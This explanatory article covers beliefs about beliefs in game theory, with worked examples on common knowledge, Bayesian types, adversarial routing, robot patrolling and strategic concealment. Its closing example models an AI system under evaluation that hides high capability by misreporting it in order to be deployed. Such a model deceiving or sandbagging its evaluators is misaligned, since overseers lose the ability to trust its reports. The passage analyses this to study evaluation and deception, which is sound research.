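# Beliefs about beliefs in multi-agent decision-making, and their part in deception and defence against it

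## What is an estimate of another agent's estimate, and why would an agent need one?

A higher-order estimate, or belief about a belief, is one agent's estimate of what another agent believes. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions based on its beliefs, such as a person, a firm or a bidding program. Game theorists took up the subject because players seldom know what their opponents know. Psychologists reached it by asking how people, and perhaps apes, understand one another. They call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others *theory of mind*. Designers of AI systems that act among other systems have since drawn on both fields.

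The case for forming such estimates is short. Ann's result depends on what Bob does. What Bob does depends on what Bob believes, and part of what Bob believes is about Ann: what she wants, what she has seen, what she will probably do next. So Ann has a reason to estimate what Bob thinks about her. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, write the opening step as an expected value. For each act a open to her, Ann simulates how likely Bob is to answer with each act b, and weighs her payoff u by those chances:

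expected payoff of a = Σ_b P(b | a) × u(a, b)

The sum is easy to compute, but P(b | a), the probability that Bob does b if Ann does a, is hard to estimate. Ann could estimate it for a revolving door from the door's past behaviour, and past behaviour is sometimes enough with people too. But when Bob's response depends on what he believes about Ann, she will mispredict it if she is wrong about those beliefs.

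### A street crossing

A pedestrian is waiting to cross a road without traffic lights as a car approaches. She will step out only if she thinks the driver has seen her, because she expects a driver who has seen her to slow down.

The driver's belief that someone is standing there is a *first-order estimate*, an agent's own estimate of a fact about the world. That person's estimate of whether the driver has noticed her is a *second-order estimate*, an estimate of another agent's first-order estimate. The driver now has reason to ask whether she thinks he has noticed her. His answer is a *third-order estimate*, an estimate of her second-order estimate.

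A driver's estimate of what a pedestrian believes can determine what he should do. Suppose he has seen her but is too close to stop gently, so he must either drive on or brake hard. Driving on is safe if she waits, and she will wait unless she believes he has seen her. He should therefore brake if she looked confidently at his windscreen and drive on if she hung back, even though in both cases he has the same view of the road and is certain she is there.

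Suppose the pedestrian gets a payoff of 1 for crossing in front of a driver who has seen her, −99 for crossing in front of one who has not, and 0 for waiting. If p is her probability that the driver has seen her, her expected payoff from crossing is p − 99(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 0.99. The driver does not know p, but he has a probability distribution over its possible values, and he only needs the probability that p is above 0.99. If his payoff is −10 for braking hard and −1,000 for hitting her, he should brake as soon as that probability exceeds 1 in 100.

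The pedestrian's own second-order estimate is often poor. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) reports experiments in which people asked about a driver's gaze could not make it out in 87 per cent of instances. Even at 5 metres, 60 per cent of the answers were "I can't see", and when people did make a judgement they were right only about 60 per cent of the time. Yet the study also found that people commonly believe pedestrians and drivers make eye contact. A pedestrian who thinks "he has seen me" is therefore usually inferring it from something other than the driver's eyes, perhaps the way the car is moving. To predict what she will do, the driver has to estimate what she has concluded, whether or not she is right.

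### Cooperation and conflict

The pedestrian and the driver need higher-order estimates even though both want to avoid a collision. Agents whose interests coincide completely can need them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) discusses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple, here named Liz and Robert, lose each other in a department store with four floors. They do not care where they meet so long as they meet. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him, so he must also expect her to expect him, and in principle this chain of expectations never ends. In practice, they find each other at the coffee bar because both love cappuccino and both know that they do.

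Sometimes an agent acts only to change a higher-order belief. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white evening gown and says it was his fault. He already knows this, and he can tell from her glare that she does too, but he wants her to know that he knows.

Agents in conflict also need to estimate each other's estimates. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) describes two rival firms in a price war. Neither firm knows the other's exact costs and financial resources, or exactly how much the other knows about its own. Before cutting prices, a firm that is short of cash will want to know whether its rival knows this, because a rival that knows may decide to outlast it.

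In *Mind Your Theory*, a review of theory-of-mind research in AI and cognitive science, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue that cooperating agents often need only shallow estimates because they can rely on social norms or a shared goal, while competing agents benefit from deeper ones. The coffee bar example fits this claim, but the driver who is too close to stop fits it less well, because he needs a third-order estimate to avoid hurting someone whose interests he shares.

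### Counting the orders

Harsanyi counts orders as above. A player's first-order expectation concerns the other player's payoffs, the second-order expectation concerns the other player's first-order expectation, and so on. He defines an expectation of order k as a probability distribution over the distributions of order k − 1 that the other player might hold. The driver's probability distribution over p is an example.

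Other fields start the count at a different number. Theory-of-mind order usually counts only the layers of other minds, so it is one lower than the count used here. Researchers who model nested beliefs in AI and psychology often use *depth of mentalising* (DoM) instead, which starts at −1. In Alon and colleagues' scheme, a DoM(−1) agent only reacts, treating other agents' moves as part of its surroundings. A DoM(0) agent infers what the other wants, and a DoM(1) agent also infers the other's beliefs.

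| Estimate | At the crossing | Theory-of-mind order | Depth of mentalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the other agent | Driver reacts to her as to any moving obstacle | – | −1 |
| First-order | Driver: someone is at the kerb and wants to cross | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order | Pedestrian: he has seen me | 1 | 1 |
| Third-order | Driver: she thinks I have seen her | 2 | 2 |

The conversion is a rule of thumb, because authors apply the labels differently. In the Sally-Anne test, a standard test for children, Anne moves a ball while Sally is away, and the child must understand that Sally still believes the ball is in its original place. This takes an estimate of Sally's estimate, which is second-order. But Wagner and colleagues place the test at DoM(0), apparently because Sally has no beliefs about the child watching her. Comparing levels across papers therefore requires first checking what the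 agents in each paper represent.

### Knowledge, belief and common knowledge

A belief, unlike knowledge, can be false. If the driver has not seen the pedestrian, she can still believe that he has, but she cannot know it. Logicians express this difference with a single axiom, that whatever an agent knows is true. Without that axiom, the same formal system describes belief. Predicting what somebody will do depends on their beliefs rather than their knowledge, because the pedestrian steps off the kerb as readily on a false belief as on a true one.

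A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. The fact is not yet common knowledge, because nobody knows that the others know it. It becomes common knowledge when one student says it aloud.

The distinction can change what people do. In a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have eaten barbecued ribs, and Cathy and Mark have sauce on their faces. None of them can see their own face. Each sees at least one messy face, so they all know that somebody is messy. But Cathy thinks she may be clean, in which case Mark would see no messy face, so she does not know that Mark knows somebody is messy.

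The cook now announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped. At the first ring nobody moves. Cathy reasons that if she were clean, Mark would have seen only clean faces, concluded that he was the messy one and reached for a napkin. He did not, so she must be messy. Mark reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring they both wipe. With k messy diners, it takes k rings. Everyone already knew that somebody was messy, but the announcement changed what each diner knew about what the others knew. Without it, nobody could have worked out that they were messy, however many times the bell rang.

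Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, showed that common knowledge strongly constrains the beliefs of people who reason by probability. A *prior* is the probability given to a claim before an observation, and a *posterior* is the probability after Bayes' rule updates it on the observation. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) illustrates both with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. The prior for heads on the next toss is 1/2. One person sees a toss land heads and moves to a posterior of 2/3, while another sees a different toss land tails and moves to 1/3. If they tell each other their posteriors, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 1/2.

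His theorem generalises this. If two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal. It is not enough for each to know the other's posterior, as a card version of Aumann's counterexample shows. Someone draws the 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each is then asked how likely it is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann answers 1/2 and Bob answers 1/3. Ann can work out Bob's answer because she knows the card is low, so it can't be the 4. Bob can work out hers because she would answer 1/2 whether the card was low or high.

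So each knows the other's number, and the numbers still differ. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, in which case Ann would know only that it was high and couldn't tell whether his answer was 1/3 or 1. They can resolve this by saying their answers aloud. When Bob says 1/3, both know that the card is not the 4. If the card were high, Ann would now have to answer 0, so when she repeats 1/2, Bob learns that the card is low and changes his own answer to 1/2.

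People who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that they may suspect each other of systematic errors, a possibility his theorem leaves out.

### Types, equilibrium and deception

In game theory, a player's *type* covers everything private to that player: its information, its aims and its beliefs about the others. In Harsanyi's price war, a firm with low costs and no knowledge of its rival's finances would become a different type if the rival's bank leaked that information to it. The term makes models much shorter to write, because an agent that is uncertain about another's aims and beliefs can treat this as uncertainty about the other's type.

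An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If Liz and Robert both go to the second floor, neither does better by going elsewhere alone. The same holds for each of the other three floors, so Robert cannot tell from a list of the equilibria which one Liz has in mind.

*Deception* is an act that an agent chooses in order to give or keep another agent a false belief, because the deceiver gains from what that agent then does. For example, a pedestrian who has seen a car may stare at her phone as she walks out, so that the driver thinks she has not seen it and brakes. She has manipulated his second-order estimate, because his false belief is about what she knows. A pedestrian who crosses against a red light because she failed to notice it also makes the traffic stop, but this is not deception because she did not act to create a false belief.

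### Where the ideas came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can keep up a convention only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969), which explains conventions, including those of language, as solutions to coordination problems like the one in the department store. The sociologist Morris Friedell had already treated common knowledge mathematically in a 1967 technical report, and Aumann later defined it independently of Lewis. Lewis came to regret the term "common knowledge" because his analysis concerned what people have reason to believe, which may be false.

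Harsanyi approached the subject through conflict. He thought game theorists had neglected games in which players lack information about one another because such games seemed to lead to an endless regress of expectations about expectations. He avoided this regress by treating each player's type as the result of a lottery whose odds all the players know.

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a man trying to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she credited the man with a purpose and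 with knowledge of how to achieve it. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out two other explanations, that Sarah was completing a familiar sequence or that she was choosing what she would have done herself. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that work on apes had still made no substantial progress on the question.

Premack and Woodruff set aside nested attributions, such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They expected apes to be poor at these and people to be not much better, and they thought about four steps of nesting were enough to make people uncomfortable.

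## What should an agent do when an adversary knows it cannot see the hazards?

An agent that cannot see a hazard can sometimes learn about it by watching someone who can. This is harder when that someone is an adversary, because the adversary's actions will depend on what it thinks the agent already knows. The two-route game below was made up for this reference and is small enough to solve by hand. The published models after it are larger games with much the same problem.

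A mover wants to cross a stretch of country by one of two routes. The long route is safe, but the short one is hazardous with probability 0.2, for example because someone may have mined it. A guard visibly blocks one route, and the mover then takes the other or turns back.

| What the mover does | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|
| Takes the short route, open and free of the hazard | 10 |
| Takes the short route, open but hazardous | −20 |
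| Takes the long route, open | 6 |
| Turns back | 0 |
| Tries a blocked route | −5 |

The guard gets the negative of the mover's payoff, so it wants that payoff as low as possible. Both sides know all these numbers, including the 0.2. The cases below differ only in who knows whether the hazard is there, and in what each side thinks the other knows.

The mover never tries a blocked route, because turning back is better, and it always takes the long route when that is the open one. The choice is harder when it finds the short route open. If p is the probability it then assigns to a hazard, entering is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, so it should enter if p is below 1/3 and turn back if p is above it. The prior of 0.2 favours entering, but the guard chose to leave this route open, and that choice may be evidence of a hazard.

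### The guard believes that the mover can see

Suppose both sides know whether the short route is hazardous, and the guard knows that the mover knows. If the short route is hazardous, the guard leaves it open and blocks the long one, so the mover turns back and gets 0 instead of the 6 it would have got from the long route. If the short route is safe, the guard blocks it, and the mover takes the long route and gets 6 instead of 10. On average the mover gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

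Now suppose that the mover cannot see the hazard, but the guard still thinks it can. The guard goes on as before, leaving the short route open only when it is hazardous. A mover that knows what the guard believes can therefore tell from the guard's position whether the hazard is there. If the short route is open, the mover turns back, and if the long route is open, it takes it. It gets 4.8 again.

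The mover does this with a third-order estimate, which is its belief that the guard thinks the mover knows where the hazards are. Without that estimate, the mover cannot exploit the guard's mistake. If it falls back on the prior, it will enter every short route it finds open, all of which will be hazardous, and average 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 6 = 0.8.

### Neither side can see

If the guard doesn't know about the hazard either, it can't base its choice on the hazard. An open short route is then no evidence either way, so p stays at 0.2 and entering is worth an average of 10 − 30 × 0.2 = 4 to the mover. The guard would lose 6 if it left the long route open instead, so it leaves the short route open every time, and the mover enters.

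### The guard can see, and knows that the mover cannot

In the case the heading describes, no fixed rule works for the guard. If it opened the short route only when that route was hazardous, the mover would infer the hazard from the guard's position, as before, and get 4.8. If it always opened the short route, the mover would take it and get 4 on average. The guard does better by always opening the short route when it is hazardous and sometimes when it is safe, so that an open short route suggests a hazard but doesn't prove one.

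Let q be the probability that the guard leaves a safe short route open. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an open short route is hazardous is

p = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

In equilibrium, p must equal 1/3. If it were lower, the mover would always enter, and the guard would stop opening safe roads. If it were higher, the mover would never enter, and the guard could open every safe road without losing anything, which would bring p back down to 0.2. Setting p to 1/3 gives q = 1/2.

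The mover must also give the guard no reason to change its strategy. When the short route is safe, the guard loses 6 by blocking it. If the guard leaves it open, its average loss is 10 times the probability that the mover enters. The two losses are equal when the mover enters 60 per cent of the time. When the route is hazardous, the guard has no such dilemma, because a mover that enters 60 per cent of the time loses 12 on average there.

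The mover finds the long route open with probability 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 and gets 6. Otherwise it finds the short route open, and entering and turning back are then both worth 0 on average. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The 60 per cent rule guarantees the mover this expected payoff whatever the guard does.

Two simpler movers do worse against a guard that has learned their habits. One trusts the prior and enters the short route whenever it is open. The guard then opens it only when it is hazardous, and the mover gets 0.8. The other always turns back when the short route is open, so the guard can leave it open whether or not it is hazardous, and the mover gets 0.

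| Case | Chance that an open short route is hazardous | What the mover does there | Mover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mover informed, and the guard knows it | 100% | Turns back | 4.8 |
| Mover ignorant, but the guard thinks it informed and the mover knows that | 100% | Turns back | 4.8 |
| Neither knows the hazard | 20% | Enters | 4.0 |
| Guard knows the hazard and that the mover is ignorant: equilibrium | 33% | Enters 60% of the time | 2.4 |
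| Same guard, mover trusts the prior | 100% | Enters | 0.8 |
| Same guard, mover always turns back | 20% | Turns back | 0 |

### What follows from the values

In every row, the mover sees a guard blocking the long route and an open short route. Depending on what the guard knows and believes, danger is certain, has a one-in-three chance, or is no more likely than under the prior. To tell which of these applies, the mover has to estimate what the guard knows and believes, because studying the road more carefully won't settle it.

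A reputation for being informed can be worth as much as the information. The mover gets 4.8 with either, twice the 2.4 it gets when the guard knows it is ignorant. But on these numbers, a false reputation helps only if the guard is more likely than not to believe it. Suppose there is a probability r that the guard wrongly believes the mover is informed, and that a guard which knows better also knows r. When r is below one half, the guard that knows better can open safe roads more often to make up for the one that is fooled, so the mover still gets 2.4. When r is above one half, that guard can't open them often enough to compensate. The mover should then always turn back from an open short route, and its value is 4.8r.

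A mover that always turns back does worse here than one that trusts the prior, because it passes up even roads that are safe four times out of five. This result depends on the hazard being fairly unlikely. Let h be the prior probability of the hazard. While h is below 1/3, a mover that trusts the prior gets 6 − 26h against this guard, which is less than the cautious mover's 0 once h passes about 0.23. In equilibrium the mover gets 6 − 18h, which falls to 0 when h reaches 1/3. From there on, the mover should turn back from an open short route.

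### A larger game, in which the adversary damages the roads

Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika (2026) study a more complex version in *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game*. One player, Blue, crosses a road network to reach a goal, and every road it uses adds to its total cost. Blue tries to minimise this total, while its opponent, Red, tries to maximise it. They take turns, and Red can raise the cost of some roads, for instance by obstructing them. Red is one of two types, which can damage different roads, and Blue starts out 80 per cent sure that it faces type 1.

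The game is easiest to follow when Red knows Blue's goal, so that only Red has a secret. Blue then has two routes worth considering. The first costs 14 against a type 1 Red and 29 against type 2, so its expected cost is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 29 = 17. The second costs 17 against type 2 but 53 against type 1, because type 1 can raise the cost of a single road on it to 50. Its expected cost is 45.8, so Blue takes the first route. Blue would take the second if it knew that Red was type 2, so a type 2 Red gains when Blue can't tell which type it faces.

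For that reason a type 2 Red holds back at the start. If Blue knew Red's type, Red's best move would be to raise the cost of a road early on the second route. With its type hidden, Red makes the same opening change as type 1 would, which would be a poor move if Blue knew its type. Blue learns nothing from the change and continues along the first route. Near the end, type 2 raises the cost of one remaining road from 1 to 25, where type 1 would raise it to 10. Blue's journey costs about 17 per cent more than it would if Blue knew Red's type.

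Throughout the opening, Blue's belief stays at 80–20. Red only needs Blue to stay on the route that suits Red, and the prior already keeps it there. Red therefore has no use for an even split, which Rostobaya and colleagues point out some earlier work treats as the deceiver's ideal because the observer is then most uncertain. The guard in the two-route game also stops well short of an even split. It raises the mover's probability of a hazard from 0.2 to only 1/3, because beyond 1/3 the mover would never enter.

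In the full game Blue has a secret too, because it is heading for one of two goals, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and Red doesn't know which. When only Blue has a secret and Red is known to be type 1, Blue sometimes sets out along the route it would take to the other goal. It does this 81 per cent of the time when it is heading for the less likely goal and 11 per cent of the time when it is heading for the more likely one. Red has to choose which set of roads to damage before the two routes part. This cuts Blue's expected cost from 19.6 to 14.51.

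Averaged over both goals and both types of Red, Blue's expected costs are as follows.

| Who has a secret | Blue's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.76 |
| Red only | 20.3 |
| Blue only | 14.7 |
| Both | 18.41 |

Blue is slightly better off when both sides have secrets than when neither does, but much worse off than when only Blue has one. It now has to both hide its goal and protect itself against whatever Red is hiding, and these aims conflict. Protecting itself in this way is an example of *counter-deception*, which means acting so that another agent's attempt to deceive fails or does that agent more harm than good. Rostobaya and colleagues use the word a little more loosely, for anything that limits the harm done by the opponent's secret.

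The conflict shows in Blue's first move. When Blue is bound for the likelier goal, 44 per cent of the time it takes the route that best protects it against Red's secret. This gives its goal away, because only a Blue with that goal goes that way. The other 56 per cent of the time, it sets off in the same direction as a Blue bound for the other goal. This keeps its goal hidden but leaves it more exposed to Red's damage. By Bayes' rule, Red's probability for the likelier goal then drops from 60 to about 46 per cent.

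On that second path, Blue can also learn Red's type from what Red doesn't do. A type 2 Red would make a particular change to the roads by the time Blue reached a certain point. If Blue gets there and the change hasn't happened, Blue knows it faces a type 1 Red.

Rostobaya and colleagues measure how much deception survives by taking the strategy Blue uses when both sides have secrets and trying it in the game where only Blue has one. Against a Red that responds as well as it can, this strategy saves Blue 0.32 compared with a strategy that hides nothing. A strategy designed purely to deceive saves 4.06, so Blue gives up most of what it could gain by deceiving in order to protect itself against Red. When only Red has a secret, Red's strategy for the two-secret game does 0.67 worse than its plain one. Rostobaya and colleagues acknowledge that part of this loss occurs simply because the strategy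 was built for an opponent with an unknown goal and makes no use of the goal when it is known.

The paper also proves that if one side's secret is worth more when the other side has one too, the other side's secret must be worth less than it would be alone. Here Red's secret gains value, adding 8 per cent to Blue's cost when Blue has no secret and 25 per cent when Blue has one, while the saving from Blue's secret falls from 22 to 9 per cent. The theorem is less informative than it sounds, since it follows from how the paper defines these percentages and would hold for any four positive costs. The figures come from computed strategies on one small network with two types on each side, and nobody has yet tested the game with people.

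### Adversaries that know a lot, a little or nothing

Researchers who plan robots' movements have also asked how much the adversary knows about the robots. Agmon (2017) reviews this work in *Robotic Strategic Behavior in Adversarial Environments* and draws from it what she calls the "paranoid conjecture", that a robot should always assume an adversary is present. Its response, however, should depend on what the adversary knows. If the adversary knows nothing of the robot's plans, the robot should act as though there were no adversary.

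Patrolling is the clearest example. Suppose a robot walks round a fence with 12 posts, reaching a new post every minute, and an intruder needs 4 minutes to get through. If the intruder knows the robot's position and routine, it will start at the post the robot has just left, and the robot will never catch it. If the intruder knows neither, it will pick one of the other 11 posts at random. The robot will reach 4 of them in time, so it will catch the intruder 36 per cent of the time without changing its routine.

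Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2011), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, consider an intruder that knows the patrol's strategy. Such an intruder can often get past a predictable patrol undetected, and sometimes it is certain to. The robots therefore have to move partly at random, with probabilities that maximise the chance of detection at the weakest point on the fence, since that is where this intruder will go. Against an intruder that knows nothing, they should maximise the average chance of detection instead. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, showed that this means visiting every point as often as possible, as a patrol with no adversary would. Random movement does this less well, so a patrol designed for an all-knowing intruder is less likely to detect an ignorant one.

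Most real intruders are somewhere in between. Agmon, Kraus and colleagues (2009) studied these cases and tested their patrols in simulation, with people playing the intruder.

A similar pattern appears when a robot has to visit every part of an area, for example to clear mines, and an adversary decides where to put the hazards. An adversary that knows the robot's path will put them at the points the robot passes most often. One that doesn't know the path can still use the map to pick places, such as a narrow passage, that any robot would have to cross repeatedly. The review reports that this sharply reduced the robot's chances of survival in tests. The robot's best response is to repeat as little ground as possible, which it would want to do anyway to save time. Agmon takes this as further support for her conjecture, but acknowledges that whether it holds beyond patrolling and covering an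 area is an open question.

Within its limits, the two-route game agrees with the conjecture. When the guard knows nothing about the hazard, the mover does best to treat the open road as if chance had left it open. But the two settings differ in what the adversary may know. The intruder at the fence may or may not know the robots' strategy, whereas the guard always understands the mover's strategy but may or may not know about the hazard and the mover's ignorance of it.

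Keidar and Agmon, in *Safe Navigation in Adversarial Environments*, come closer to beliefs about beliefs. An evader crosses a map towards a safe house while a pursuer tries to intercept it. Neither can see the other unless they are in the same place, but one or both may know where the other started. If the pursuer knows where the evader started, it can work out any predictable path from there, so the evader has to move partly at random. If the pursuer doesn't know, the evader can follow a fixed path. The pursuer can still work out the path from every possible start, but it doesn't know which path to watch, so it can only head for places where many of its interception routes meet.

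In one case, the evader knows where the pursuer started, but the pursuer doesn't know where the evader started. Oddly, in simulations of this case on randomly generated maps, an evader that used its knowledge reached safety much less often than one that ignored it. The pursuer knew that the evader had this information and assumed the evader would use it, but the evader planned as though the pursuer hadn't thought of this. Keidar and Agmon recommend that the evader ignore its knowledge of the pursuer's starting position.

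That advice is sound for their evader, but the information isn't harmful in itself. In a zero-sum game, extra information can never lower what a player gets in equilibrium, because the player can always ignore it. The evader did badly because its third-order estimate was poor. It used the information without allowing for the pursuer's estimate of what the evader knew. A pursuer that wanders at random makes no such estimate, and they prove that the evader should then take the shortest path.

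An agent can also try to change what the adversary knows. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Talmor and Agmon, 2017) considers an intruder that can watch only part of a fence patrolled by robots. Because the robots move partly at random, they can make that part look exactly as it would if there were more of them. Dummy robots, which cannot detect anything, can serve the same purpose.

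### Hiding what one cannot see

The mover in the two-route game loses half its value when the guard learns that it is ignorant, so it has a good reason to hide its ignorance, which is difficult if its movements reveal it. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) studies an attacker in that position. The attacker crosses a grid towards a target using a map that is detailed in some places and coarse in others. Where the map is coarse, it has to treat a whole block of cells as one and move with the same probabilities in each of them, so it can avoid an obstacle there only by luck.

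The attacker is one of two types. Type 1 has a map that is detailed near the start and coarse near the target, and type 2 has the reverse. The defender watches the first part of the journey and then puts up one of two barriers. Barrier 1 is the worse of the two for type 1, and barrier 2 is the worse for type 2. The defender knows both maps but not which one the attacker has, and initially considers the two types equally likely.

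A type 1 attacker could use its detailed map to pick its way through the obstacles near the start, but only type 1 would go that way. The defender would recognise it and put up barrier 1. So at one point on the grid it takes the other type's path with probability 0.358. When the defender sees an attacker on that path, Bayes' rule gives it

0.5 × 0.358 / (0.5 × 0.358 + 0.5) = 0.264

as the probability of type 1. At that belief both barriers are equally good for the defender, and it chooses between them at random. The attacker's average payoff rises from −0.978, when the defender knows its type, to −0.841. This is an improvement of 14 per cent, or about 30 per cent if one leaves out the first part of the journey, which costs the same either way.

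The paper's solution depends on the assumption that the attacker commits in advance to a rule for choosing its path and the defender responds to that rule. In this solution, the defender chooses each barrier half the time. By the paper's payoffs, a type 1 attacker that was free to change its mind would always take the other type's path, which would give it about −0.35 over the rest of the journey instead of −0.67. To prevent this, the defender would have to put up barrier 1 about 85 per cent of the time. The attacker's average payoff over both types would still be −0.841, so the benefit of concealment doesn't depend on the attacker committing in advance.

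An attacker also has to gain more from concealment than it loses. When Guan and colleagues raise the prior probability of type 1 to 0.8, that attacker imitates the other type only 9 per cent of the time, which leaves the defender with almost the same belief as before, a 26 per cent probability of type 1. The guard in the two-route game also adjusts to the prior, opening safe roads more or less often to keep the mover's probability of a hazard at 1/3. When the prior for type 1 is only 0.2, both types take the same path every time and the defender puts up barrier 2. To bring the defender back to 26 per cent, a type 2 attacker would sometimes have to turn off into the obstacles near the start. Its map is coarse there and it could get stuck, so it accepts the barrier that is worse for it.

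## How can an agent work out what another agent believes?

Ann knows that a prize is in box A. Bob at first thinks it is equally likely to be in A or B. He then gets a private clue that points to the right box 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clue pointing to A raises his probability for A to 0.8, and a clue pointing to B lowers it to 0.2. Ann can't see the clue, but she knows how reliable it is. She therefore thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob's probability for A is 0.8, and a 20 per cent chance that the clue misled him and his probability for A is 0.2.

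Bob now walks towards one of the boxes. There is a 90 per cent chance that he heads for the one he favours and a 10 per cent chance that he heads for the other, perhaps through carelessness. Ann sees him walk towards B.

| Bob's clue | Ann's probability before | Chance that he walks towards B | Product | Ann's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Points to B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

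The products add up to 0.26, so Ann's probability that Bob is misled has risen from 0.20 to 0.69 (0.18 / 0.26). She listed the beliefs Bob might hold, worked out how he would act on each, and updated the probability of each when he acted. Most methods for estimating another agent's beliefs extend this procedure.

As in Harsanyi's definition, Ann's second-order estimate is a distribution over distributions. Reducing it to an average can lead her to the wrong prediction. Before Bob moved, the average of his possible probabilities for A was 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, but his actual probability was either 0.8 or 0.2. If he will bet on a box only when he is at least 75 per cent sure of it, Ann would predict from the average that he won't bet. In fact he is certain to, because either clue leaves him 80 per cent sure of one box.

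The result also depends on what Ann assumed about how Bob acts. If he wandered at random, she could learn nothing about his clue from his walk.

### How a type holds a whole chain of beliefs

Ann's calculation stops at the second order, but Bob may wonder what Ann thinks he believes, and she may wonder about that in turn. Harsanyi's types represent this whole chain of beliefs. If both know that Ann has looked in the boxes and that Bob has had a clue, each has two possible types.

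| Type | Probabilities for the other's type |
|---|---|
| Ann, who saw the prize in A | Bob with clue A: 0.8; Bob with clue B: 0.2 |
| Ann, who saw the prize in B | Bob with clue A: 0.2; Bob with clue B: 0.8 |
| Bob with clue A | Ann who saw A: 0.8; Ann who saw B: 0.2 |
| Bob with clue B | Ann who saw A: 0.2; Ann who saw B: 0.8 |

Moving from row to row of the table gives higher-order estimates. If Bob has clue A, he assigns a probability of 0.8 to Ann having seen the prize in A, in which case she would assign 0.8 to his having clue A. He assigns 0.2 to her having seen it in B, in which case she would assign only 0.2 to his having clue A. This is Bob's third-order estimate. Following the rows one step further gives Ann's fourth-order estimate, and the same four rows are enough to continue to any order.

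In general, a type is a probability distribution over states of the world, and a state of the world specifies the physical facts and everybody's type. The table shows that this definition works even though it defines types in terms of types. It requires only that agents know their own beliefs, so if Ann is certain where the prize is, she can't think that she might be unsure. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that under mild mathematical conditions, every chain of beliefs that doesn't contradict itself corresponds to some type.

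The table grows when the players are unsure about more things. If Bob suspects that Ann hasn't looked in the boxes, the table needs a third type of Ann. Likewise, the two-route game needed an extra type when the guard might wrongly think the mover was informed.

In this example, Harsanyi's lottery over types assigns probability 0.4 to each of the two cases in which the clue is right and 0.1 to each of the two in which it is wrong, and all four rows follow from it by Bayes' rule. If Bob instead thinks his clue is 95 per cent reliable while Ann still thinks it is 80 per cent reliable, each person's rows make sense separately, but no single lottery can produce both. The clue would have to be right 80 per cent of the time to produce hers and 95 per cent of the time to produce his. Beliefs that come from a common lottery are called consistent. Most game theory assumes consistency, although in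 a precise mathematical sense almost all possible combinations of beliefs are inconsistent.

### Players who believe in different games

Players can disagree about who can see what and what everyone wants, as well as about the odds. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, model such cases with influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem whose arrows show what affects what and what each player sees before choosing. They start with a diagram of the real situation and note which diagram each player believes is correct. They then attach to each of those the diagrams that the player thinks the others believe, and so on. Hypergames, a family of models often used to study deception, also give each player its own version of the game.

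In their example, a human evaluates an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and otherwise low. The system knows its capability and reports it, truthfully or not. The human then decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets a payoff of 1 if it is deployed and −1 if it isn't, and the human gets 0 for not deploying. The human is testing for honesty, but the system believes the test is for dangerous capabilities.

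| | Actual game | Game the system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The capability and the report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff for deploying an honest system | 1 | 1 if its capability is low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff for deploying a dishonest system | −5 | 1 if its capability is low, −5 if high |

In the actual game, the system should tell the truth, since the human can see when it lies and will then refuse to deploy it. In the game the system thinks it is playing, always reporting low capability works, because the human would still get 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average from deploying, which is more than 0. So the system hides high capability, and the human notices and doesn't deploy it. Its average payoff is 0.8, compared with 1 for honesty. Part of its mistake is the false second-order belief that the human doesn't know its capability.

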